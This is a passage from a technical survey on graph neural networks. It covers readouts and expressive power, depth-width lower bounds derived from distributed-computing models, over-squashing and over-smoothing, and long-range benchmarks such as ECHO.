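The proof is again by induction, with neighbourhoods defined by the original edges only. After t layers, a node in A and a node in B have the same vector if their t-hop neighbourhoods match. At t = 0 this holds because their starting vectors agree. Suppose it holds after t − 1 layers, and take two nodes with matching t-hop neighbourhoods. The nodes and their neighbours have matching (t − 1)-hop neighbourhoods, so the two nodes' vectors and pooled messages agree.

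The summaries are also equal. The pairing of A with B matches all nodes up to L hops, and therefore up to t − 1 hops, so both graphs contain the same collection of vectors after t − 1 layers. The two nodes therefore get the same new vector. After L layers, each node has the same vector as its partner, so a final readout gives the same result for both graphs.

Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, prove a more general form that covers networks whose aggregation counts identical messages only up to a fixed number, while the readout may count without limit. No node in A or B has more than two neighbours, so counting only up to two is no restriction there. They also show that if no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, as in corridors and most road maps, the first-order node properties that such networks can compute are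 exactly those expressible in graded modal logic extended with statements of the form "at least k nodes in the graph satisfy …". The condition on the meeting cell z in Visitall is of this kind.

Readouts add more when nodes can have any number of neighbours. Funk and Kojelis construct a six-layer network that determines whether the edges of a directed graph form a strict linear order, in which every node has an edge to every later one. They prove that a graph with n nodes has this form if and only if it has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 walks of two edges. A linear order on three nodes has three edges and one such walk. Reversing the edge from the first node to the last produces a cycle, which still has three edges but has three such walks. A network can compute these totals by adding over neighbours and over the whole graph. Two-variable logic with counting, which researchers had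 considered a possible match for such networks, cannot express the property of being a linear order. However, any two nodes of a linear order share an edge, so recognising one does not require information to travel far.

### Identifiers and an unrestricted readout

One layer can be enough if nodes have unique identifiers and the readout is sufficiently powerful. Loukas points out that each node can collect its neighbours' identifiers in a single layer, with a width proportional to the largest number of neighbours. The readout can then reconstruct the whole graph from these lists and compute anything computable about it, including the distance between two marks. Loukas leaves this case out of the formal results because it departs from how GNNs are meant to work, and the paper's lower bounds are for networks without a readout.

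This breaks the assumption of anonymity. With identifiers, two neighbourhoods match only if their identifiers match as well, and two graphs whose nodes all have the same identifiers and the same lists of neighbours are the same graph. The power of the readout does not break the proof, which already allows any function, but the method depends on it. (A readout that adds vectors of a fixed width has limited room for such lists.)

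Random starting values can replace identifiers, since two nodes are unlikely to draw the same ones. *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (2020) studies such networks. A readout can use the random values to detect that two nodes received a message from the same neighbour, so the 2L proof does not strictly cover the two earlier planning networks by Ståhlberg and colleagues, whose starting vectors are partly random. In their paper on learning without supervision, Ståhlberg and colleagues note that random values add expressive power for instances of a fixed size, whereas they want policies for instances of any size. The proof applies to their policy-gradient networks and to the basic network in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024), because all starting vectors in these networks are zero.

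### Counting the cells of a corridor

An anonymous network can also output a distance far beyond 2L if the number of nodes determines that distance. In a corridor with the robot at one end and the goal at the other, V\* is the number of cells minus one. The network of Funk and Kojelis counts nodes by setting a value of 1 at every node and adding these values in a readout. Subtracting 1 then gives V\* for a corridor of any length, without any messages between cells.

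The proof assumes that two possible inputs have the same neighbourhood counts but different distances. This assumption fails if every input is a single corridor with marks at its two ends, because a longer corridor always has more nodes.

The shortcut also depends on the type of readout. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) distinguishes readouts that count, which can express that exactly three nodes have some property, from readouts that can only express that at least one node has it. A sum is a counting readout. A mean also distinguishes lone corridors by length, since one marked cell among n gives an average of 1/n. But a network with a maximum readout gives the same output for all lone corridors of 2L + 2 edges or more.

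Counting cells fails when the number of cells does not track the distance. For example, a side room of 20 cells adds 20 to the estimate without lengthening the route. Even in a corridor on its own, the number of cells stays the same when the robot moves, so the count alone cannot determine which move is better. A network can subtract the robot's distance from the starting end, but only while a readout can determine that distance. In the corridor of 125 cells, a 30-layer network can output the correct value of 124 at the start and still be unable to distinguish forward from back in the middle. A test of whether a network measures distance therefore has to vary the number of cells independently of the distance.

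## How depth and width limit a network together

A network with as many layers as the graph's diameter can carry a signal from any node to any other. It can still fail, because each node's vector holds a limited number of bits, and signals from many nodes may have to pass through the same few vectors.

Suppose nodes x and y each have 1,000 neighbours of their own, numbered 1 to 1,000 and each holding one bit. A single edge between x and y joins the two groups, so the diameter is 3. The task, known as set disjointness, is to determine whether some number has a 1 on both sides. Two people who each hold one of the lists can't always do this with certainty by exchanging fewer than 1,000 bits, so at least 1,000 bits have to cross the edge x–y. If every vector has 4 values of 16 bits each, at most 64 bits cross in each direction per layer, or 128 in total, so the network needs at least 8 layers.

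### When a network can compute anything

Loukas proved an equivalence between GNNs and LOCAL algorithms, which implies that a GNN can compute every computable function of a connected graph if it has unique node identifiers, unrestricted message and update functions, at least as many layers as the graph's diameter, and unlimited width. The width must be unlimited because every node collects a description of the whole graph. Describing an arbitrary graph of 1,000 numbered nodes takes 499,500 bits, one for each pair of nodes, whereas a vector of 64 32-bit values holds 2,048. Many tasks, such as computing hop distances, need far less information than a description of the whole graph, but the theorem covers all computable functions.

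Width restricts a network only if each value has a limited number of bits. The Weisfeiler-Lehman test repeatedly gives every node a new label that encodes its old label and those of its neighbours, and anonymous networks cannot distinguish more graphs than this test can. Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024), in *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs*, prove that one real number per node is enough to match the test. Their construction starts by assigning each label the square root of a different prime. Different collections of these roots never have the same sum, so the sum over a node's neighbours determines how many of them have each label. The numbers need enough digits for this to work, and in experiments on random graphs the number of bits needed seemed to grow with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Loukas's lower bounds assume that each value has about log n bits in a graph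 of n nodes, which is the length of a node identifier.

### A cheap route with many edges

Edge weights illustrate the trade-off between depth and width. In one example graph, edges of weight 1 connect neighbouring cells in a row of 101 cells, c0 to c100, and edges of weight 1,000 connect every cell to a hub. The hop distance from c0 to c100 is 2, but that route goes through the hub and has a total weight of 2,000. The lowest-weight route runs along the row, with 100 edges and a total weight of 100.

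A wide network needs only three layers. In the first, each node collects its own edges, with their weights and the identifiers of their endpoints. In the second, the hub receives the lists from all the cells, and in the third it sends the complete map to every cell. The update function at c100 can then compute the route with the lowest total weight without further messages. The map has 201 edges, each taking 24 bits (two 7-bit identifiers and a 10-bit weight), so it fits into 151 values of 32 bits.

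A network of width 1 that runs the Bellman-Ford algorithm from c0 needs a layer for every edge of the cheapest route.

| Layers | Estimate at c30 | Estimate at c100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 2,000 |
| 99 | 30 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 |

Nerem and colleagues prove that a network with minimum aggregation needs at least K layers to reproduce K steps of this algorithm on every graph. On this graph, however, a narrow network could use fewer layers, because the hub could add up the weights along the row and send the total to c100. To rule this out, a graph needs so many rows that no short summary of them is enough.

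### Messages of limited size

Distributed computing models this situation with CONGEST, which is the LOCAL model with each message limited to b bits. The limit b is usually of order log n, enough for a few identifiers or edge weights per message, as in *Distributed Approximation Algorithms for Weighted Shortest Paths* (Nanongkai, 2014).

Loukas used CONGEST to obtain lower bounds for GNNs. Suppose no CONGEST algorithm with b-bit messages solves a given problem in fewer than d rounds. Then no GNN without a readout solves it with fewer than d layers if its width is at most (b − log₂ n)/p, where p is the number of bits per value.

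The proof turns a GNN into a CONGEST algorithm. Each node sends its current vector and its identifier, which take wp + log₂ n bits for width w, and the receiver computes the GNN's message from them. This avoids sending the message itself, which could be much longer than the vector. If a narrow network solved the problem in too few layers, this algorithm would solve it in too few rounds, contradicting the assumed lower bound.

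The theorem allows arbitrary message and update functions and unique identifiers, so the resulting bounds also hold for anonymous networks and for ordinary small neural networks. It applies only to deterministic networks.

### The bound for shortest paths

For every width w, there are graphs of n nodes with a diameter of order log n on which a GNN needs a depth of at least order

√( n / (w log² n) )

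to compute the length of the cheapest path between two given nodes. The same bound holds if the answer only has to be correct within a constant factor, such as 2 or 100. On other graphs, whose diameter is only 4, the depth still has to grow like the cube root of n/(w log n).

Loukas took this result from *Distributed Verification and Hardness of Distributed Approximation* (Das Sarma, Holzer and colleagues, 2010). The graph in that paper consists of many paths of equal length and one tree. The tree has as many leaves as each path has nodes. The first leaf has an edge to the first node of every path, the second leaf to the second node of every path, and so on. Any two nodes are close because a route can go up the tree and down again. The first leaf is the source s, and the last leaf is the target t.

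Two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, each have a string with one bit per path. The edge from s to the start of each path has weight 1 if Alice's bit for that path is 1, and an enormous weight otherwise. Bob's bits set the weights of the edges between the far ends of the paths and t in the same way. The edges along the paths have weight 1, and all other edges, including those of the tree, have the enormous weight.

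If both strings have a 1 at the same position, the corresponding path gives a low-weight route from s to t. Otherwise, every route includes at least one large-weight edge. The large weight is set to n times the permitted error factor, so an estimate of the distance within that factor is enough to tell the two cases apart. Any method that estimates the distance this well therefore solves set disjointness for Alice and Bob, which takes at least as many bits of communication as there are paths.

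These bits can travel along the paths, which have plenty of capacity but take as many rounds as a path has edges, or through the tree, which takes fewer rounds but forces all the bits through a few edges near the root. Das Sarma and colleagues make this precise by having Alice simulate the left part of the graph and Bob the right part. In every round, each of them stops simulating one more column of nodes at the far end, where the other's string may have had an effect. The only messages they then lack come from the tree. If it is a binary tree of depth h, Alice and Bob can supply these messages by exchanging at most 4hb bits per round. This works as long as the number of rounds is less than about half the length of a path.

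The formula contains an unspecified constant. The values below set it to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, so only their ratios are meaningful.

| Nodes | Width 1 | Width 16 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 13 | 6.3 |
| 100,000,000 | 376 | 94 | 47 |

Making the network four times as wide halves the lower bound on depth, so width is a weak substitute for depth here. Increasing the graph's size from a million nodes to a hundred million multiplies the bound by 7.5.

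Counting the bits in the construction shows how large a graph must be before the bound matters. A graph with about a million paths (2²⁰) of 1,024 nodes each has a little over a billion nodes, a tree of depth 10 and a diameter of 22. At a width of 1 with 32-bit values, each message is 63 bits, including the identifier. Alice and Bob then exchange at most 2,520 bits per round, so a network needs more than 400 layers. With a million nodes, arranged as 32,768 paths of 32 nodes, the lower bound is only about 15 layers, against a diameter of 12. At a width of 64, the bound is smaller than the diameter. The theorem therefore matters for how requirements grow, but it gives no useful number for a network of ordinary width on a graph of a few hundred nodes.

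The bound is nearly the best possible. Henzinger, Krinninger and Nanongkai (2015), in *A Deterministic Almost-Tight Distributed Algorithm for Approximating Single-Source Shortest Paths*, give a CONGEST algorithm that finds almost exact distances in roughly √n + D rounds, where D is the diameter. Their algorithm also shows that the problem doesn't require a layer for every edge of the lowest-weight path, as Bellman-Ford does.

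The difficulty disappears when edges have no weights. *A Faster Distributed Single-Source Shortest Paths Algorithm* (2017) notes that finding the hop distance from one source to every node takes a number of rounds proportional to D, the graph's diameter. A narrow network with enough layers is therefore enough for a planning corridor where every step counts the same.

### Diameters, cycles and spanning trees

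Some problems need high capacity even without edge weights. According to Loukas, computing the diameter of a graph with n nodes requires a network of width w to have a depth of at least order n/(w log n), even on some graphs whose diameter is a small constant. At a fixed width, doubling the number of nodes nearly doubles this minimum depth. Estimating the diameter within a factor of 3/2 requires a depth of at least order √n/(w log n).

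Detecting a cycle of a given length can require many layers, even though the cycle's nodes are all close together. On some graphs with n nodes, a network of width w needs depth of order n/(w log n) for odd lengths from 5 upwards, and √n/(w log n) for even lengths from 4 upwards.

The argument for cycles of ten edges again uses Alice and Bob. Each has q nodes on the left, q on the right, and a string with one bit for each of the q² left-right pairs. Wherever a bit is 1, its owner connects that pair by a path of four edges. A single edge joins each of Alice's 2q nodes to Bob's corresponding node. A cycle of ten edges exists exactly when both have connected the same pair, since it uses four edges on each side and two in between. So q² bits have to cross 2q edges, which takes on the order of q/b rounds. The graph has up to about 6q² nodes, so q is of order √n.

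Checking a solution can even take more rounds than finding one. Das Sarma and colleagues point out that building a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all nodes without forming a cycle, takes a number of rounds proportional to the graph's diameter. Checking whether a given set of edges is a spanning tree takes about √n rounds on some graphs of small diameter.

Loukas shows that, on graphs with n nodes, a network of constant width needs a depth of order n²/log² n to solve three hard problems, including finding the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. This holds even if each layer can do unlimited computation.

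### An experiment with 240 networks

Loukas tested whether depth times width, which the paper calls capacity, predicts how well a trained network detects 4-cycles (cycles of four edges). The graphs came from a lower-bound construction and had 8, 16, 24, 32 or 44 nodes, with average diameters from 4 to 11. For each size there were 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, half of them with a 4-cycle. The networks had depths of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and widths of 2, 10 and 20. Loukas trained each combination of depth and width four times per graph size, for a total of 240 networks. Every node had a unique identifier as input.

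On graphs of up to 16 nodes, even small networks classified all test graphs correctly. On larger graphs, no network exceeded 95% accuracy, and on the largest the best accuracy was below 80%. For graphs of a given size, accuracy rose with a network's capacity, which is its depth times its width. A network counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%. Almost every network with at least the smallest capacity that succeeded on its graph size was also successful, whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. This comparison appears to rest on the two smallest graph sizes, since no network succeeded on larger graphs.

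Information needs at most four layers to go round a 4-cycle, and every network had at least five, so the distance round the cycle does not explain the failures. Insufficient capacity does, but other factors could too. For example, the number of training graphs stayed at 1,000 while the graphs grew, which may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. Loukas stresses that an experiment cannot verify that the bounds are tight, because training may have missed better weights. The theory gives a necessary capacity, not a sufficient one, so it doesn't imply that depth and width are interchangeable.

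The details of the data also matter. Loukas explains in *What graph neural networks can and cannot learn* that the graphs had directed edges and were often disconnected, and that making the edges undirected makes the task much simpler. When the same node had a different identifier in each graph, the networks did not generalise to new graphs. The paper also describes two other tasks, in which a network had to verify that a set of edges connects two given nodes or connects all nodes. Modestly sized networks solved these on graphs with hundreds of nodes, but none did on a graph with 1,741.

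### Communication capacity

Depth times width describes only the network, although the bottleneck also depends on the graph. In 2020, Loukas, in *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, introduced a measure that includes both. The communication capacity between two separate groups of nodes is the largest number of values that the network can send between them in one run. If the two groups make up the whole graph, it is at most

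cut × Σ min(mᵢ, wᵢ) + Σ γᵢ

where both sums run over the layers. The cut is the number of edges between the groups, counted twice if messages go both ways. In layer i, mᵢ is the number of values in a message, wᵢ is the width, and γᵢ is the size of any global vector that all nodes share. In the example of x and y, eight layers of width 4 give 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 values of 16 bits, or 1,024 bits, just above the 1,000 that the task requires.

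Loukas applied this to the task of identifying a graph regardless of how its nodes are numbered. The capacity required grows at least in proportion to n for trees and to n² for connected graphs in general. The theorem applies to networks in which either a fixed number of nodes or nearly all nodes can determine the answer from their own final vectors.

These results hold on average over random graphs as well as in the worst case. A random tree has an average diameter of order √n, so a requirement based on depth alone would be much weaker than the capacity of order n that the theorem requires.

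The accompanying experiments used 420 networks, with depths from 2 to 8 and widths from 1 to 16, on twelve tasks. Each graph consisted of two halves joined by a single edge. To classify 99% of general graphs correctly, networks needed capacities of 4, 8, 24 and 112 for graphs with 6, 8, 10 and 12 nodes. Doubling the number of nodes from 6 to 12 raised the required capacity 28-fold, whereas growth in proportion to n² would have raised it only fourfold. Deep and wide networks of equal capacity mostly did equally well, except when a network had too few layers for messages to cross the graph.

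Capacity estimates have since become a design tool. *How Wide and How Deep?* (2025) derives a formula for choosing a network's width and depth from a capacity estimate.

### Bounds from 2024 to 2026

Even one step of the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can be expensive. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, prove that on some graphs with m edges and diameter D it requires a depth of at least order

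D + m/(wp)

where w is the number of values in a message and p the number of bits per value. Collecting the neighbours' labels takes a single layer. The cost comes from choosing new labels out of a limited supply so that different combinations never get the same label anywhere in the graph, which requires coordination between distant nodes.

This bound applies to networks that must always be right. One layer is enough if a small probability of error is acceptable and there are enough labels, of order n² divided by that probability. Each node then applies the same randomly chosen hash function to its combination, with messages of order log n bits. Cui and colleagues note that it remains open whether similar lower bounds hold for typical graphs.

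According to *On the Computational Capability of Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a GNN with a constant number of layers and a width of order n cannot determine whether a graph is connected, assuming that the circuit complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is unproved. For networks without a readout, the distance argument already gives this conclusion and does not need the assumption. *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses graphs without short cycles to show that certain graph features useful in optimisation require a depth of order log n in general.

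Transformers don't depend on the graph's edges to pass information, because every position can exchange information with every other. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and Bechler-Speicher (2025) prove that constant depth is enough for many graph problems if the width grows in proportion to n, while other problems need a width of order n². *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) uses CONGEST to show that some tasks that transformers can solve require GNNs of similar depth to be much wider, with a width of nearly order n.

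*Escaping Oversquashing* (Marcoccia, 2026) separates capacity from distance with the Two-Radius task. In this task, n sources and n targets all have edges to a few central nodes, so every source is two hops from every target. Each source holds the answer for one target, and the answers are the numbers 1 to n in some order. There are n! possible orders, so the vectors that carry the answers through the central nodes must hold at least log₂(n!) bits in total, which is 525 bits for 100 targets and about 8,530 for 1,000. A single vector of 64 values with 32 bits each has 2,048 bits, enough for 100 targets but not for 1,000.

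Even if the shared vector holds enough bits, each target must also pick out its own answer from it. Suppose a target's output is the sum of one term that depends only on the target and another that depends only on the shared vector. Swapping two targets' answers then changes both outputs by the same amount, although one should rise and the other fall. Marcoccia proves that such a network fails on some orders no matter how large the shared vector is.

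## What happens to accuracy as layers are added

Adding layers lets a graph neural network reach more distant nodes, but accuracy often stops improving after a few layers and then gets worse. The distance limit cannot explain this decline, because a deeper network can reach every node a shallower one can. Researchers have proposed several other causes and still disagree about which matters most.

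### Four kinds of failure

A graph neural network under-reaches when the answer depends on a node that is more edges away than the network has layers. Barceló and colleagues had described this limit, and Alon and Yahav (2020) named it in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*. One can test for under-reaching by changing the distant node's input, which has no effect on the output if the network has this limit.

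Alon and Yahav also introduced the term over-squashing for the loss of information when signals from many distant nodes have to fit into one vector of fixed size. Changing one distant node's input still affects the output, but too weakly to be useful. Even on the training graphs, accuracy falls as each vector has to summarise more nodes, though wider vectors improve it.

Over-smoothing is the tendency of node vectors to become alike as a network gets deeper, because each layer mixes the vectors of neighbours. When it happens, the differences between vectors become small relative to the vectors themselves. The relative size matters because shrinking every vector to a thousandth of its size also shrinks the differences, but leaves the nodes just as easy to tell apart.

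Vanishing gradients can affect any deep network, not only graph networks. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. For a weight in an early layer, the gradient is a product that includes a factor for every later layer. If most of these factors are below 1, the product is close to zero and the early layers hardly learn. The network then fails even on tasks that need no distant information, and the tiny gradients are directly observable.

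These failures can occur together. Gutteridge, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DRew*, considered it unclear which of over-smoothing, over-squashing or vanishing gradients was the main reason accuracy falls with depth.

### How strongly a distant node affects the output

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, study over-squashing through sensitivity, the derivative of one node's final vector with respect to another node's starting vector. For networks that add up neighbours' vectors with fixed weights, they prove that

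‖∂hₗ(v) / ∂h₀(u)‖ ≤ (cβw)ᴸ · (Sᴸ)(v,u)

Here hₗ(v) is the vector at v after all L layers, and w is the width. β is the largest weight in the network, and c is the steepest slope of the activation function, the simple nonlinear function each layer applies to every value. S(v,u) is the fixed share of u's vector that enters v's update, and it is 0 unless u is v or a neighbour of v. The factor (Sᴸ)(v,u) multiplies the shares along each L-step walk from u to v, where a step may stay in place, and adds the products.

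If u is more than L edges from v, no such walk exists and the bound is 0, so under-reaching is the extreme case of low sensitivity. Even when u is within L edges of v, the bound can be very small. For example, in a binary tree where information flows only towards the root and each node averages its two children's values, each added layer doubles the number of leaves the root has to summarise and halves the effect of a single leaf.

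| Layers | Leaves | Change at the root if one leaf changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.000001 |

If the nodes added their children's values instead, the effect of one leaf on the root would stay at 1. But the root would have only the total, which isn't enough to recover the individual values. A weak signal and limited capacity are therefore separate problems, although people use "over-squashing" for both.

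Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, recommend giving up the word for a similar reason. They distinguish a computational bottleneck, where too many messages flow into one node over all layers, from a topological bottleneck, where few edges connect two parts of a graph. A square grid has no topological bottleneck, but the number of messages flowing into a node grows quickly with each layer. A node with a thousand neighbours has a computational bottleneck after a single layer, so the problem can arise even between adjacent nodes.

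Di Giovanni and colleagues tested their theory with a task in which one node has to output the label of another node r edges away. Each network had exactly r layers, the minimum needed for the label to reach the first node. One was the graph convolutional network (GCN), in which each layer takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and applies an activation function. For a GCN, the second factor of the bound depends only on the shape of the graph.

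| Graph | Second factor at distance r | At r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with extra crossing edges | (3/2)^−(r−1) | 0.026 |
| Ring | 2^−(r−1) | 0.002 |
| Clique joined to a path | 2^−(r−2) / (r√(r−2)) | 0.0001 |

Accuracy followed the order the bound predicts. All four networks did worst on the clique with a path and best on the ring with crossings. At some distances, the same network solved the task perfectly on one graph and did no better than guessing on another. Depth was the same in both cases, so vanishing gradients alone cannot explain the difference. Wider GCNs also solved the task at greater distances.

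Larger weights or a greater width raise the first factor of the bound for all pairs of nodes, so nearby nodes still have far more influence than distant ones. With minimum aggregation, however, the signal need not fade. In the Bellman-Ford algorithm, raising the source's starting estimate by 1 raises the estimate at every node it has reached by 1, at any distance. The decay thus comes from averaging, and a network can pass along a distance estimate without averaging.

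Adding many more layers than the distance requires creates a different problem because gradients can vanish. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that gradients shrink exponentially with depth if the weights and activation functions make every layer shrink its input. They conjecture that for a given graph shape, with limits on width and weights, there is a distance beyond which no number of layers works.

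### The tree-matching experiment

Alon and Yahav's main experiment uses binary trees whose edges point towards the root. Each leaf has a letter and a different number of blue nodes attached to it. The root also has some blue nodes, and the network has to output the letter of the leaf with the same number of blue nodes. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from tree to tree, so the root needs information from all the leaves. They tested trees of depth 2 and upwards, calling the depth the problem radius, and gave each network one more layer than the radius.

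A GCN and another network that simply adds up messages fitted the training data perfectly up to radius 3, but the GCN's training accuracy fell to 70% at radius 4. Two networks that weigh or filter incoming messages reached 100% at radius 4, but no network did at radius 5. Alon and Yahav attribute the difference to the last step, where a network with attention, which weighs each message by its relevance to the receiver, can ignore the root's irrelevant child, so one vector has to summarise only half the leaves.

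These figures are for training accuracy. The networks gave wrong answers on training examples they had processed tens of thousands of times, so the problem was fitting them, not generalising to new ones. Under-reaching was not the cause, because the networks had enough layers for information from the leaves to reach the root.

Lack of room in the vectors does not fully explain it either. Alon and Yahav count how many different trees a vector must distinguish at radius r and require

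2^(32w) > (2^r)! / 2^(2^r − 1)

for vectors of w values with 32 bits each. With the width of 32 that they used, this allows a radius of up to 7. At radius 5, where every network failed, the count amounts to 87 bits, while the vector holds 1,024. Even a width of 512 was enough only for radius 7 in practice. As Alon and Yahav note, training does not necessarily find a good encoding even if one exists.

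The later network in *Anti-Symmetric DGN* (2022), which had wider vectors, generally beat the original networks, except at radius 5. *Rewiring with Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) let each layer collect information from one hop farther away, which raised the attainable radius by one.

Alon and Yahav also looked for over-squashing in real data. QM9 contains about 130,000 small molecules, and earlier researchers had found that eight layers worked best for predicting their properties. Connecting every pair of atoms in the last layer reduced the error by 42% on average. No two atoms in the same molecule were more than 10 edges apart, in at least 90% of the molecules none were more than 8 apart, and networks with ten layers did no better than the originals. This rules out under-reaching as the main problem. The evidence for over-squashing is weaker, because the changed layer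 also gives every atom a summary of the whole molecule, which may help for other reasons.

### Why deep networks fail on citation graphs

The belief that GNNs should be shallow comes largely from results on graphs such as Cora, in which nodes are scientific papers, edges are citations and the task is to predict each paper's subject. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) traces the belief to a remark in the appendix of the original GCN paper that two or three layers gave the best results on its datasets. A paper's subject depends mostly on its own text and its close neighbours, so further layers add little, which explains why accuracy does not rise with depth but does not explain why it collapses.

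*Wide & Deep Learning for Node Classification* (2025) compares a GCN on Cora with a version that keeps the averaging in every layer but drops the learned matrices.

| Layers | GCN accuracy (%) | Without learned matrices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 80.5 |
| 8 | 57.4 | 80.7 |
| 16 | 27.0 | 80.2 |
| 32 | 27.2 | 78.4 |
| 64 | 24.2 | 72.8 |

At 16 layers, both versions average neighbours' vectors 16 times, yet one is 53 percentage points more accurate. Averaging alone therefore does little harm up to that depth, though it may account for the smaller fall at 64 layers. *Towards a deeper GCN* (2025) also found that a GCN on Cora deteriorates badly beyond eight layers while a simplified version stays stable. It attributes the difference to the learned matrices, which it says intensify over-smoothing. Depth itself was not the obstacle, because GCNs with 32 layers worked well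 when trained a few layers at a time.

Park and colleagues go further and argue that researchers have mistaken another effect for over-smoothing. When they removed the averaging from 128-layer networks, leaving ordinary neural networks that ignore the graph, the differences between node vectors still shrank about as fast. With averaging alone, the differences shrank much more slowly. They shrink in the full network mainly because all the vectors collapse towards zero, a familiar problem in deep networks that also causes vanishing gradients. The starting weights strongly affect this result, and Park and colleagues point out that common GNN software sets them using a scheme poorly suited to the usual activation function.

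They then tried two standard remedies. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation rescales the values in each layer to a common range. With both, GCN accuracy stayed stable at up to 1,024 layers on most of the eight datasets (memory limited the depth on two). In another test they gave all nodes the same starting vector, so the nodes were completely over-smoothed before the first layer. GCNs still reached at least 91.3% of their normal accuracy on five datasets, because nodes with different numbers of neighbours develop different vectors.

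Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica add that the usual measures of over-smoothing are poor indicators of accuracy. Doubling all the weights can turn a shrinking difference between vectors into a growing one without making the nodes any easier to classify. Conversely, if the nodes of each class collapse to a separate point, the vectors are very smooth but the nodes are easy to classify.

*Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) argues that this problem is specific to GNNs, not just the ordinary difficulty of training deep networks. Training sends error signals backwards through the layers, and the same averaging smooths these signals too. According to the paper's analysis, the two kinds of smoothing interact and training settles early on poor solutions. The experiment without learned matrices cannot distinguish between these accounts, because removing the matrices makes training easier under either one. Both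 attribute the fall in accuracy on citation graphs to training rather than distance.

### Benchmarks that are meant to require distance

To study distance, researchers need tasks in which distant information matters. The Long Range Graph Benchmark, from 2022, was an early attempt, with three tasks on molecules and two on images. Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues report in *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2025) that the best results on one of its peptide tasks improved by 6.5% in the first year, 1.3% in the second and not significantly in the third. Tönshoff and colleagues re-evaluated the benchmark in 2023 and showed that scores depend heavily on how carefully people tune each network, so a gap between two designs may reflect tuning rather than ability to use distant information. Bamberger and colleagues found in 2025 that the peptide tasks are effectively local. This fits with Park and colleagues'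 observation that networks for this benchmark usually have fewer than six layers.

Miglior and colleagues built a benchmark, ECHO, in which the distances are known. Its synthetic part has 10,080 graphs of six shapes, including lines, grids and trees, with diameters from 17 to 40. One task is to compute each node's distance from a marked source, another is to compute each node's eccentricity (its distance to the node farthest from it), and a third is to compute the diameter of the whole graph. For each network and task, Miglior and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings, with up to 40 layers for most networks, and kept the best.

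| Network | Layers (source distance) | Average error | Layers (eccentricity) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 40 | 2.10 | 26 | 5.23 |
| GIN | 34 | 2.23 | 25 | 4.87 |
| A-DGN | 28 | 1.18 | 40 | 4.98 |
| SWAN | 40 | 0.90 | 32 | 4.84 |
| GPS | 26 | 0.47 | 17 | 4.76 |
| GRIT | 40 | 0.12 | 32 | 5.09 |

GCN and GIN are standard message-passing networks. A-DGN and SWAN are message-passing networks whose design keeps signals from fading. GPS and GRIT also let every node exchange information with every other node, so the distance limit does not apply to them.

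The search consistently selected deep networks for these tasks, as expected if shallow ones cannot reach far enough. On source distances, SWAN and GPS improved greatly with more than 17 layers, whereas GCN and GIN stopped improving or got worse. Reach does not explain the remaining differences. In a 40-layer GCN, the source's signal can reach every node, yet the error is almost twice that of a 28-layer A-DGN.

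Eccentricity was hard for all the networks to predict, including those that connect every pair of nodes directly. Errors were lowest for the most common eccentricities and higher at both extremes, which is typical of networks that output something close to the average.

Newer designs have lowered some of these errors. In *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization*, Carotti, Pacini and colleagues (2026) use a network that also passes messages on a coarser copy of the graph. They report errors of 0.035 for source distances but still 3.46 for eccentricity. *NearFormer* (2026) ranks first on eccentricity among the networks compared in its paper, but several others do better on diameter.

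ECHO also includes molecules with diameters from 17 to 40, and one task is to predict the electric charge of each atom. Miglior and colleagues regard this as a long-range task, but the results are less clear than for the synthetic graphs. Most networks were about equally accurate at all depths, and the best GCN had only eight layers. If the charges depended strongly on atoms 17 or more edges away, message-passing networks should improve as added layers bring those atoms within reach. Similar accuracy at all depths would also be expected if nearby atoms determine most of the charge.

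A benchmark based on a physical model of magnetism, which Carotti and colleagues also use, offers a more direct check. Each point on a square lattice has a target value that depends on all other points. The benchmark also gives the exact contribution of all points within a given number of hops. The error from using only that contribution to predict the target indicates how much accuracy a network loses by having no information from further away.

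### How to read an accuracy curve

Suppose a node has to output the label of a marked node exactly 8 edges away, and nothing nearby gives a clue. Because of under-reaching, accuracy should stay at chance through seven layers and can rise only from the eighth. If a readout instead has to output the distance between two marked nodes 8 edges apart, accuracy can rise at four layers, because the signals can meet halfway. When a dataset contains many different distances, accuracy should rise gradually, since each added layer brings more of the nodes within reach.

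If accuracy stops rising when the number of layers reaches the distance the task is known to require, that is good evidence of under-reaching. An earlier rise means the network is using information from nearer nodes. If accuracy stays low even with enough layers, as in the tree-matching experiment, the distance limit still holds, but something else prevents the network from using the information that reaches it.

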